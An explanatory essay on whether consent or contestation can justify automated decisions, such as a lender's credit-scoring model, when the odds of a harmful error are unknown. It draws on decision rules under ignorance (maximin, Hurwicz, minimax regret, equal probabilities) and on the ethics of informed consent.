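# Consent, contestation and the justification of automated decisions under uncertainty

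## Automated decisions, authority and what affected people do not know

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or largely by itself. Governments use such systems to allocate welfare benefits, housing and visas. Companies use them to price insurance, screen job applicants and grant or refuse loans. The person the decision is about, the decision subject, can rarely inspect the system. The organisation that uses the system and is responsible for it, the decision maker, often cannot explain it, and in many cases nobody knows how likely a harmful error is. Two of the justifications that philosophers and lawyers have proposed for this power give the decision subject a role. She might consent to it, or she might have a right to contest what it does to her.

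Suppose a woman applies for an £8,000 loan to replace the car she drives to work. Every lender open to her scores applicants by computer, so her only alternative is to go without the loan. The lender she applies to bought its scoring model from an outside vendor. A loan officer sees a number and a recommendation on a screen. The lender refuses the loan, and nobody on its staff can say what lies behind the number or the recommendation.

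The applicant is invented, but her situation is close to British practice. The Bank of England ran the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers. Of the 196 firms that answered, 86% used AI, and outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as high-materiality, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The detailed findings describe only the 105 firms that responded in full, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. The figures for credit are lower. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* cites an earlier round in which 16% of firms used AI to assess credit risk and a further 19% planned to. On staff who cannot interpret their own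 model, the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants thought the traditional emphasis on understanding how inputs map to outputs was no longer tenable for increasingly complex models.

### From data to a refusal

The vendor started with records of past loans, which listed facts about each borrower, such as income, existing debts and bank transactions, and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A training program then repeatedly adjusted the model's internal numbers until the model's outputs closely fitted those outcomes. The model uses those numbers to combine a new applicant's data into a score, here a 14% estimated probability that she will default.

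Someone has to set a threshold before a score can lead to a decision, and the lender set its own at 10%. The usual rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* sets out in general form, is to multiply the probability of each kind of error by the loss it would cause and choose the option with the smaller expected loss. Suppose the lender makes £800 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £7,200 on one that fails. If *p* is the probability of default, lending has an expected loss of 7,200 × *p*, and refusing has an expected loss of 800 × (1 − *p*) in forgone profit. The two are equal at *p* = 0.10. At *p* = 0.14, the expected loss is £1,008 from lending and £688 from refusing, so the lender refuses.

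That sum leaves out her own losses. Suppose a wrongful refusal would cost her £2,000 in wages, and the lender gave her losses the same weight as its own. The expected cost of refusing becomes 2,800 × (1 − *p*), the threshold rises to 28%, and she gets the loan. A complete sum would also include the harm to her of a debt she could not repay, which would lower the threshold. The threshold therefore depends on whose losses someone chose to count, and that choice cannot be derived from statistics.

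Errors can enter at every stage. Her credit file may list a stranger's debt. The training records may label anyone who once fell three months behind as a defaulter, even if they later paid in full. The lender also learns very little about which refusals were mistakes, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay those loans. The choice of model matters too. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) asks whether the engineers could have chosen among several models that performed about equally well but treated particular people very differently, and whether a minor change in the input data would have reversed the outcome.

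Some errors remain even when all of this goes right. If the estimated 14% risk of default is exactly correct, then about 860 of every 1,000 applicants with that score would repay, but the lender refuses all 1,000, and nobody can tell which 860 they are. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a similar case, in which a chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 exposed people from 1.0% to 1.5%. About 15 of them fall ill, about 10 of those would have fallen ill anyway, and no test can show which 10. A refused applicant is in much the same position, since even a perfect record of the lender's error rate would not tell her whether her own refusal was an error.

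### Who decides, how, and for what

Refusing a loan is an exercise of power. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) adopts a definition under which one agent has power over another when it can significantly affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires and the other cannot do the same in return. A lender can stop an applicant from buying a vehicle, and she can do nothing comparable to the lender. How much such power matters depends partly on how deeply it affects her, how much of her life it covers and how many people the same agent can reach. Automation can greatly increase that reach. A branch manager could refuse only the people who came to one branch, while a vendor whose model serves ten lenders can change who gets credit at all ten with a single update.

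Lazar judges power by three standards, which he also calls "what", "how" and "who". The "what" standard concerns ends, such as whether the lender is trying to avoid loans that people cannot repay or to find customers who will pay the most in late fees. The "how" standard concerns the way the lender uses its power, including whether it treats like cases alike, relies on proper evidence, gives reasons and hears challenges. The "who" standard concerns whether the lender, and the vendor behind it, are entitled to make the decision.

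Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the *how* standard and "authority" for the *who* standard, whereas Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, use "legitimacy" for the *who* standard. On their usage, a decision maker is legitimate if it is morally entitled to hold its power. This is more convenient for asking about consent, because consent is primarily a way of giving somebody an entitlement they would otherwise lack.

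Stone and Mittelstadt argue that even a very good model could not by itself settle who is entitled to make a decision. They imagine someone with an excellent record as an investor whose friend spends impulsively and picks bad investments. The investor cares about the friend and would make better choices, using fair and careful procedures, but is still not entitled to take over the friend's finances. Accuracy and fairness describe how someone would use a power, but they don't give that person the right to use it.

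Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, disagree and tie legitimacy to results. On their view, power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends and no feasible alternative would do so better. Lazar replies that part of the objection to power does not depend on results. When one party can shape another's life and the other has no control in return, the arrangement strains the weaker party's freedom and the equality between them, even if the stronger party behaves impeccably. Good results may outweigh this objection without answering it.

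The friend example needs care when applied to lending, because the friend owns the savings, whereas the £8,000 belongs to the lender, who may ordinarily choose its borrowers. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that firms that set loan conditions may already hold legitimate power under laws made by a legitimate state. But they argue that if automation brings in a new party, or alters an existing party's power, it creates a new relation that needs its own legitimation. They reject Johannes Himmelreich's view that AI creates no new demand for legitimation where it serves a system that was already coercive. In the applicant's case, the doubt is mainly about the vendor, because whatever entitles a bank to choose its borrowers does not obviously entitle a software firm to decide what counts as a default for ten banks at once.

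A public agency has less discretion, since it cannot reply that the money is its own. For such agencies, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, because a state claims to govern through rules and reasons as well as correct results. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) goes further and requires that the chain of authorisation behind a governing decision end in a human being. On that view, a decision whose chain ends in an algorithm cannot be traced to a person, and no technical improvement to the algorithm would change that.

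A particular use of power may also be justified even when the people using it have no legitimate claim to it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, whose regime was illegitimate but had an overriding reason to enforce its laws against murder.

### Acceptance is not entitlement

Social scientists often use "legitimacy" in a different sense. Following Max Weber, they call an institution legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. That belief matters in practice, because a lender that the public distrusts will lose customers and may change its conduct. But the public can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Enron and Volkswagen, which had good reputations until their misconduct was exposed. They expect automated systems to widen the gap between perceived and actual legitimacy, because people stop questioning what they deal with every day, computers seem objective,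 and trade secrecy hides the relevant evidence.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), conducted with the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in November 2024. Perceived benefits outweighed concerns for AI that assesses how likely a person is to repay a loan, but only 24% of respondents had heard of this use, so the result is weak evidence of approval. The UK government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, asked people to choose between pairs of possible AI uses and found them averse to AI that assesses the risk of failing to repay a loan. The two results need not conflict, because a person can see some good in a technology and still prefer almost any other use of it. But the apparent public view of automated lending changed with the form of the question, and a lender's moral entitlement to use it cannot depend on how a survey is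 worded.

### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and unawareness

In decision theory, a person chooses under *risk* only when she knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Hansson observes that, strictly speaking, almost nothing outside games with fair dice and coins meets this definition. In practice, people treat a probability as known when long experience supports it. A lender that has made 200,000 loans of the same kind to the same kind of borrower, in steady economic conditions, and has seen 3% of them fail can reasonably treat the next such loan as a choice under risk.

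Now the lender offers the product to people who earn their living through delivery apps, a group it has hardly served before. Its analysts think between 4% and 15% will default, but they cannot narrow the range. This is a case of *uncertainty*, in which the probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

*Ignorance* is the extreme case. The lender switches on a new model for customers of a kind that neither it nor the vendor has any data about. It can list what may happen to each applicant, namely a correct approval, a mistaken approval, a correct refusal or a mistaken refusal, and it has no information at all about how often each will occur. (Decision theorists have devised rules for choosing in this condition, though they disagree about which is best.)

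With *unawareness*, the list of possibilities is itself incomplete. Suppose a payments company changes the codes it attaches to transactions, and the lending model starts to classify rent as gambling. If nobody at the lender or the vendor had thought of this possibility, they could not have assigned it a probability.

Whether a decision is made under risk or uncertainty depends on the person, so it can differ between two parties to the same decision. The lender's analysts may be choosing under risk while the applicant faces uncertainty. Giving her the analysts' figure would not necessarily remove that uncertainty. Hansson points out that experts make mistakes, and that for a non-expert the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the danger. He does not regard it as irrational for non-experts to take that chance into account.

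### Why a visible model can still be an untested one

Opacity, an affected person's inability to learn how a system reaches its outputs, is a separate problem. Its different causes call for different remedies.

The vendor may keep the model secret. Northpointe, for example, treats the COMPAS algorithm, which informs decisions about pre-trial detention in the United States, as its intellectual property. Even if a vendor disclosed the complete code, an applicant would not understand the decision any better, because the model itself can be too complex. A machine-learning model can weigh relations among millions or billions of quantities, with jumps and reversals that match no rule a person would think of. Lazar notes that even leading researchers often cannot say why a particular model works.

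She may also not know that a system judged her. Stone and Mittelstadt class this, along with secrecy, as "operational" opacity, and point out that people cannot consent to something they don't know about. This gap is by far the easiest to close, since a sentence on the application form would do it. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain a complex system in technical detail, but still wants consumers to understand when AI is in use, what role it plays and what they can do if something goes wrong.

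Whether a model is opaque or transparent does not determine whether its odds are known. Suppose the lender's secret model has run unchanged for six years on a stable group of borrowers, and the lender has compared every score with what happened next. Nobody outside can see how the model works, but its record is well documented. Several firms at the Bank of England's roundtables wanted more weight on testing and monitoring outcomes and less on tracing a model's inner workings. Now suppose a rival publishes its entire method on its website, a list of ten questions with points for each answer. Anyone could easily work out the score, but the rival built its points table in a period of low interest rates and full employment, and nobody knows how it will perform in a recession. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar distinction in engineering, between the failure rate of a component with a long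 service record and an expert's estimate for a new type of component. The difference is experience of use, since an engineer may have the full drawings of both.

The measured record of a secret model is incomplete. It covers the people who got loans, but gives much less evidence about mistaken refusals unless the lender sometimes lends at random to people the model would turn down. The record also goes out of date when the model changes. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a forum of regulators and firms, discussed how little control firms have over changes that vendors make, often at short notice (Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026)). Lazar argues that people who do not know how others reach decisions about them must allow a substantial chance that the process is unreliable. Because the lender holds the figures, opacity can leave an applicant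 uncertain about odds that the lender knows quite well. Publishing a trustworthy error rate would help her even if the model stayed secret, but the lender can do so only if it knows the rate.

The applicant may face both problems at once: she cannot see how the model works, and nobody can tell her how likely it is to wrong her. Can consent justify the lender's power over her when the odds of a harmful error are unknown? If not, can a right to contest the decision justify it?

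## How to choose when no probabilities are known

Suppose a lender lets the applicant choose between its scoring model and a loan officer who would read her file and decide without the model. The model is new, and nobody has a record of how it scores applicants like her. If every sensible person in her position would choose the model, the lender would have a partial justification for using it on her. Whether they would choose it depends on how a person should choose without probabilities, and decision theorists have disagreed about that since the 1950s.

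With probabilities, the orthodox method is to maximise expected utility. A *utility* is a number that represents how much reason there is to prefer an outcome. If option *a* gives utility *u*(*a*, *s*) when the world is in state *s*, and that state has probability *p*(*s*), then

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over all the states. The lender's 10% threshold came from the same method, with losses in place of utilities.

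The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates expected utility with a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If partial relief has a utility of 90, a cure 100 and death −100, then at even odds B and C each have an expected utility of 0 and A has 90. She should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. With the same utilities, B would have the highest expected utility if she were more than 95% sure that it was the cure.

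The applicant has no such odds. She can distinguish three states, according to how well the model suits people like her, and she can put a rough utility on each outcome:

| | Model suits people like her | Model is mediocre for them | Model misjudges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decision | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Human decision | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The utility of 10 might represent a cheap loan by the afternoon, and the −2 a refusal that other lenders can see on her file. The loan officer is slow and offers more expensive credit, regardless of how well the model works. The expected utility of the automated decision is 10*p*₁ + 4*p*₂ − 2*p*₃, compared with 1 for the human decision. She knows every value in that formula except the three probabilities.

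### Four rules and two answers

Under **maximin**, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, she chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Formally, she chooses the option *a* with the highest value of min *u*(*a*, *s*), where the minimum is taken over the states *s*. That value is 1 for the loan officer and −2 for the other option, so she asks for the loan officer.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) sets it out. She picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best outcome, gives the remaining weight to the worst, and maximises

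*H*(*a*) = α × max *u*(*a*, *s*) + (1 − α) × min *u*(*a*, *s*).

The automated decision scores 10α − 2(1 − α), or 12α − 2, and the human one scores 1. She therefore chooses the automated decision if α is above 0.25. At α = 0 the **Hurwicz rule** is the same as maximin.

Under the much older principle of insufficient reason, she treats the states as equally likely if nothing favours one over another. With *n* states, she chooses the action *a* that maximises (1/*n*) × Σ *u*(*a*, *s*). The automated decision averages (10 + 4 − 2)/3 = 4 and the human one averages 1, so she chooses the model.

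**Minimax regret** comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Her regret in a state is the gap between what she got and the best she could have got in that state:

*r*(*a*, *s*) = max *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*), with the maximum taken over every available option *b*.

She then picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. The automated decision has regrets of 0, 0 and 3, because it does worse only in the third state, where the loan officer would have given her 1 instead of −2. The human decision has regrets of 9, 3 and 0. The maximum regret is 3 for the automated decision and 9 for the human one, so she chooses the automated decision.

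Two applicants with the same table and the same information can therefore give opposite answers. One puts a weight of 0.2 on the best outcome and asks for the loan officer, and the other puts 0.4 on it and chooses the model. Neither has miscalculated or missed a fact about the model. (John Rawls and John Harsanyi disagreed in a similar way over maximin and equal probabilities when they asked what principles people would choose for a whole society.) It is therefore not true that all such applicants would accept the automated decision, or that all would refuse it.

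It doesn't help the lender that most of the rules favour the model here, because equal probabilities and minimax regret would both favour the loan officer if a misjudgment scored −12 instead of −2. The four rules are certain to agree only when one option is better in every state. A good enough right of appeal, for example, could raise the −2 above 1, which would make the model better in every state, and the two applicants would then agree.

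### Objections to each rule

The disagreement would matter less if only one of these rules were rational. Each of them faces a serious objection, however.

Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. If the 10 in the table were 10,000 and the −2 were 0.9, she would still have to ask for the loan officer under maximin. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, imagines two people who find a plastic bag in a park. One offers the other a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, in which case the person receiving the offer owes a penny. Maximin requires that person to decline. The rule can also make evidence useless. As the economist Charles Manski notes in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), a person who follows maximin may ignore the data from a trial, whatever they are. Testing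 the model on 5,000 people like the applicant might make misjudgment look very unlikely, but her worst case would still be −2 if misjudgment remained possible.

The Hurwicz rule considers the best outcome as well as the worst, but ignores those in between. She could change the 4 in the table to 9 or −1 without affecting the score. She also cannot use evidence about the model to set α, because α measures her own optimism.

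The result of assuming equal probabilities depends on how she divides up the states. "The model misjudges them" might cover five faults: it classifies irregular pay as unemployment, confuses people who share an address, penalises anyone who has recently moved, miscounts joint accounts, or relies on records from before a recession. If she lists these as five states, each with a utility of −2, there are seven states in all. Although the model is the same, the automated decision now averages (10 + 4 − 10)/7, or about 0.57, so she should ask for the loan officer.

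Under minimax regret, adding an option she doesn't want can reverse her choice. Suppose a specialist lender charges a fee and accepts only people whom the mainstream models misjudge. Its utilities for her are −2, −2 and 8. The best available outcome in the third state is now 8, so the model has a regret of 10 there. The maximum regrets become 10 for the model, 9 for the loan officer and 12 for the specialist, so she switches from the model to the loan officer because of a lender she will not use. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), this kind of failure is very widespread with regret-based rules. Manski does not think it is a sound reason to dismiss minimax regret, and cites Amartya Sen's argument that such consistency conditions cannot be judged apart from the context of a decision. That argument has some force in the loan case, since the specialist's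 existence suggests that models often misjudge people. But that is new evidence about the states, and the reversal happens even if she learns nothing from it.

### Milnor's comparison

In *Games Against Nature*, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) began by listing conditions that a good rule might satisfy, then asked which rules satisfied them. Three of his conditions distinguish the four rules.

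Two of the conditions are already familiar. Adding an option should not change the ranking of the others, and neither should splitting a state into duplicates. The third is that a bonus should not affect the choice if the person gets it whichever option she chooses. Suppose a charity promises the applicant 5 extra units if the model turns out to misjudge people like her, whichever decision she chose. The automated decision now gives 10, 4 and 3, and the human one gives 1, 1 and 6. Their worst outcomes are 3 and 1, so under maximin the bonus makes her switch to the automated decision.

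| Condition | Maximin | Hurwicz | Equal probabilities | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An added option changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A split state changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bonus common to all options changes nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each rule fails one condition, and no other rule could meet all three. Given some basic requirements, such as preferring an option that is better in every state, the equal-probabilities rule is the only one that meets the conditions on added options and bonuses, and it fails the condition on split states.

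Later authors have derived different rules from different assumptions. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, derives equal probabilities from two of the axioms behind expected utility. Jörg Stoye gives eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz found four conditions under which only the best and worst outcomes can matter, and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) treats their result as a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. If some states are always worse than all the others, a person can ignore those bad states without violating the axioms.

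The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that the trouble with splitting states is not peculiar to equal probabilities. His proof needs only three options and three states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A and B each give the same outcome in state 2 as in state 3, so if splitting a state in two makes no difference to the choice, she can merge those two states. A then gives 2 in one state and 1 in the other, and B gives the reverse. She has no reason to think either state likelier, so she should be indifferent between A and B. She should also be indifferent between B and C, because each gives 1 in one state and 2 in the other two. If indifference is transitive, and adding a third option never changes how she ranks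 the other two, she must be indifferent between A and C. But C is better than A in state 2 and never worse.

We must accept either that A and C are equally good or that the division into states matters. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule imply the first, because the two options have the same best and worst outcomes, but Gustafsson finds it harder to believe than the second. He suggests treating two states as distinct only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, and admits that this would probably make the number of states far larger. Schwarz objects that someone who had seen 1,000 ravens, all black, might then have to bet that the next one would not be black, because there are many more ways of not being black.

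This does not make the four rules equally good, and few people would turn down the million pounds in the park. But an applicant who asks for the loan officer need not be following maximin. She might use the Hurwicz rule with a weight of 0.2, or divide misjudgment into five states. To prove her irrational, the lender would need a rule without a comparable fault.

### Does she really have no probabilities?

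The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that some uncertainty cannot be measured. He meant cases where nobody knows the relevant frequencies, or the event is in some sense unique, or the decision is important and once-and-for-all. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and later Savage developed what became the standard reply, now called Bayesian. On their account, a probability can be a degree of belief rather than a frequency, and a person reveals it by how she is willing to bet. If her choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency, she acts as though she had a probability for every state, even if she has no statistics.

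Schwarz takes this view. He doubts that anybody is ever unable to assign probabilities, at least vague ones, because he finds every rule for choosing without them terrible. His objection has some force in the loan case. On the utilities in the table, the human decision can have the higher expected utility only if the probability of misjudgment is above one half. A Bayesian would ask an applicant who refuses the model whether she thinks it is more likely than not to misjudge people like her. If she doesn't, her refusal looks like a mistake.

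Even if the Bayesians are right, the lender does not get a single answer, because degrees of belief can differ from person to person. An applicant who puts the probability of misjudgment at 0.8 should ask for the loan officer, one who puts it at 0.3 should choose the model, and both may be consistent. We could rule one out only if the evidence fixed a single probability for everyone, and here there is hardly any evidence. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, doubts that a workable theory of such probabilities is possible, and notes that Savage's axioms require beliefs to be consistent but not accurate. Savage himself thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a *small world*, in which a person can think through in advance everything she might later learn.

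A different reply is that reasonable people do not always choose as if they had probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One has 50 of each colour and the other has an unknown mixture. A person can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but preferred the 50–50 urn for either bet. No probabilities fit that pattern. Someone who prefers the 50–50 urn when betting on red must think red less than 50% likely in the other urn. By the same reasoning, they must think black less than 50% likely there too, but the two probabilities have to add up to 100% because every ball is red or black.

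Ellsberg's evidence was informal, and a later experiment suggests that the pattern is not universal. Alex Voorhoeve and his co-authors measured the odds at which people became indifferent between known and unknown bets. Contrary to their expectations, they found that assuming equal probabilities predicted the choices substantially better than rival theories did. Nor does the popularity of a choice make it rational. Ellsberg reports that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa favoured the conclusion that people need more drill in following the axioms. More importantly, some people keep these preferences after reflecting on the axioms, because they understand the argument and still give weight to how little they know.

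*Imprecise probabilities* can represent that. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2014) reviews proposals to replace a single probability with a set of them. The chance of heads for an untested coin, for example, might be anywhere from 45% to 55%. In the best-known version, by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person works out the expected utility of each option under every probability in the set and compares the options by their lowest figures. This accounts for the preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's example. If the share of red balls in the unknown urn might be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected prize of $40, against $50 from the known urn.

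Suppose the applicant knows only that the probability of misjudgment lies between 10% and 60%. The expected utility of the automated decision could then be as low as 0.4 or as high as 8.8. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, she asks for the loan officer because 0.4 is less than 1. Under Truman Bewley's alternative, she prefers an option only if it does better under every probability in the set. Neither option does, so his rule does not rank them. If she knows nothing about the probability, the set contains every possible value, the lowest figure for the model is −2, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule gives the same result as maximin. Imprecise probabilities describe her knowledge more accurately than a single number would, but she still has to decide how cautious to be.

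A little more evidence might end the disagreement. If she knew that the probability of misjudgment was at most 40%, the expected utility of the automated decision would be at least 1.6, whatever the chances of the other two states. The model would then be better under every probability in the set, so Bayesians and followers of both rules could agree without knowing the exact error rate. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends that policy research in general combine data with assumptions that people find credible and report the range that results. He warns against the "lure of incredible certitude", the temptation to get an exact figure from assumptions that nobody can defend.

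### When the table has columns missing

Everything so far assumes that the applicant has listed all the states. Under unawareness, some are missing from her list. Before the payments company changed its transaction codes, nobody had thought of a state in which the model would classify rent as gambling, so the table had no column for it. Maximin requires the worst outcome in any state, assigning equal probabilities requires the number of states, and regret requires the best outcome in each state. She cannot work out any of these from an incomplete list. She could add a column headed "something else", but she would have no utilities to put in it.

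Probabilities don't cover possibilities that a decision-maker hasn't thought of because, as Svetlova and van Elst explain, they express ignorance only of *which* event on a list will occur. She also can't rely on updating her beliefs when a surprise comes. Binmore argues that someone who learns of a possibility she had never considered may reasonably rethink everything, and may even reverse her view of which of two older possibilities was more likely. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) apply the point to people who take advice from AI systems. Many studies test only whether a person trusted the system to the right degree, which presupposes that she already knows the relevant states, goals and alternatives. Benk and Sokol argue that working these out is often the hard part.

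One remedy is to lengthen the list. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that, for catastrophes from advanced AI, some teams write detailed scenarios of harm while insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and costly each would be. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. A lender could hire people to imagine how its model might fail. This would add some of the missing columns, but the lender could never show that the list was complete.

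Unawareness is not automatically a reason to prefer the loan officer. The row of 1s in the table is based on the assumption that somebody has thought of everything that can go wrong when a tired official reads a file, and nobody has done that either.

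## Whether people can consent to what nobody can predict

Decision theory cannot show that every sensible applicant would choose the lender's model, but the lender may not need that. An applicant's own agreement might entitle the lender to use the model on her, whatever others would choose. People regularly agree to things whose odds nobody knows. In the first human trial of a drug, neither the volunteer nor the researchers know how likely it is to harm her, yet the researchers treat her signature as permission.

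Consent gives permission by waiving a right. A dentist who pulls out a patient's tooth commits an assault unless the patient agreed to it. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, define an act by a person *P* as valid consent to some action if and only if *P* waives her right against the action by performing that act. The waiver is usually narrow. A patient who lets her doctor draw blood has not let anyone else draw it, and she has not let the doctor hug her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* includes this narrowness in the structure of consent, since a person agrees to an action under a certain description.

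Most accounts set four conditions for consent. The person must have the capacity to make the decision, she must agree voluntarily, the other party must give her the relevant information, and she must understand enough of it. Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* describes several cases that fail these conditions. An officer threatens a protester with unjust imprisonment unless he joins a research study. A doctor gives a patient a sedative that makes her less concerned about risks, then proposes an operation. Another doctor does not mention that removing a man's prostate will make him sterile.

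It is less obvious what right a loan applicant waives. She has no right to the lender's £8,000, so the lender needs no permission to keep it. But she has some claim over her bank records and over who may judge her by them, and her consent could let the lender run those records through a vendor's model. Data protection law has its own rules on explicit consent. Her consent might also give the vendor the entitlement it otherwise lacks. In the political argument that Stone and Mittelstadt set out, when a person freely gives up part of her freedom because she thinks it serves her interests, the resulting power is an extension of that freedom.

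### The argument that nobody can consent to the unknown

Writers on medical ethics use "ignorance" for any lack of knowledge, which is wider than its meaning in decision theory. Some of them argue that certain kinds of ignorance make informed consent impossible:

1. Valid consent to a treatment requires an adequate understanding of its consequences.
2. For some treatments, nobody can have that understanding beforehand.
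3. Therefore nobody can give valid consent to those treatments.

Susan Dodds and Karen Jones argued in 1989 that a woman considering surrogacy cannot know before the pregnancy whether she will become deeply attached to the child, so she cannot take those feelings into account when she agrees to give the child up. The philosopher L. A. Paul made a more general version of the argument in her 2014 book on *transformative experiences*, which teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and may also change what she cares about. Her main example is becoming a parent. Others have since applied the idea to psychedelic therapy. In these cases, a doctor may tell the patient everything, including that her feelings are unpredictable, but she still lacks an understanding that no further disclosure could supply.

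Daniel Villiger rejects the conclusion. In *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, one of the published responses to him, Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) summarise his position as the claim that such ignorance does not necessarily invalidate a decision. Part of his evidence is a study of 21 people who chose to have a limb amputated because it felt foreign to them, and who were very happy with the result. Many people with this condition rehearse by tying up a leg and using crutches, so they have some idea of what to expect. Most surrogates also do not regret their decision. Villiger admits, however, that regret is poor evidence about understanding. A treatment may change a patient so that she likes a result she would once have refused, and a patient who fully understood a gamble may regret it because she lost.

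His theoretical argument is more useful for the loan. Doctors have to inform patients so that patients can make their own decisions instead of deferring. A doctor can tell a patient that some consequences are unpredictable, and the patient can understand that. Nobody can have a duty to disclose what nobody knows, so the doctor has then disclosed everything required. If the patient still couldn't consent, doctors would have to withhold the treatment, and a rule meant to protect patients' choices would prevent them from choosing it.

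That last point is strong, but the step before it is doubtful, because a doctor can do everything required of her and still not receive valid consent. Dougherty imagines a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. A medic can pull him out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could free him safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter will collapse and kill him first. She could also prop up the structure with a beam, which would crush his foot. They share no language, and her gestures convey only that she could move him. He gives a thumbs-up. The medic has not failed in any duty, but Dougherty concludes that the thumbs-up is not valid consent, because the refugee does not know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. She should instead do what is best for him. Villiger therefore also needs to claim that knowing that the consequences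 are unpredictable can be enough understanding for valid consent.

A surrogate knows what will happen but not how it will feel. The loan applicant can imagine a refusal quite well, but she doesn't know how likely a mistaken one is, and the model may have faults that nobody has thought of. She can't learn the error rate by rehearsal, as someone might tie up a leg to learn what losing it would be like. But the lender can easily explain that nobody knows the rate, and she can understand that.

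### What she would have to know

In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich describe a "standard view" that disclosure and understanding have the same content. On this view, the person asking for consent must disclose certain facts because the other person has to understand them. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, requires a research subject to know of "all inconveniences and hazards reasonably to be expected". Some defenders of the view require disclosure of every fact that bears on the person's interests, and others require disclosure of every fact she would consider relevant to her decision. Both tests cover the model's error rate for people like the applicant. Nobody knows that rate, so on a strict reading her consent to the model is invalid.

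That reading would also invalidate a great deal of medical research. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment on trial had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. When asked whether the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment, 64% did not say that it did. If the standard view were correct, researchers would have been experimenting on many people without valid consent. One would expect an outcry over that, but there has been very little.

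Millum and Bromwich test the view with two cases involving a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first case, the researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both and adds that there may be unknown risks, and the participant understands her and agrees. In the second, she also knows about C but withholds it. She says the same words, and the participant again understands her and agrees. His consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, although he is equally able to protect his interests in both. His understanding is also the same in both, so it cannot explain the difference.

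They argue that disclosure prevents *illegitimate control*. A researcher who withholds a relevant fact controls the participant's decision, even if her motives are kind. She must therefore disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to his decision and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. Understanding is a separate and much smaller requirement. The participant must understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to permit. He need not understand the risks, because people can agree to an action without knowing everything that may follow from it.

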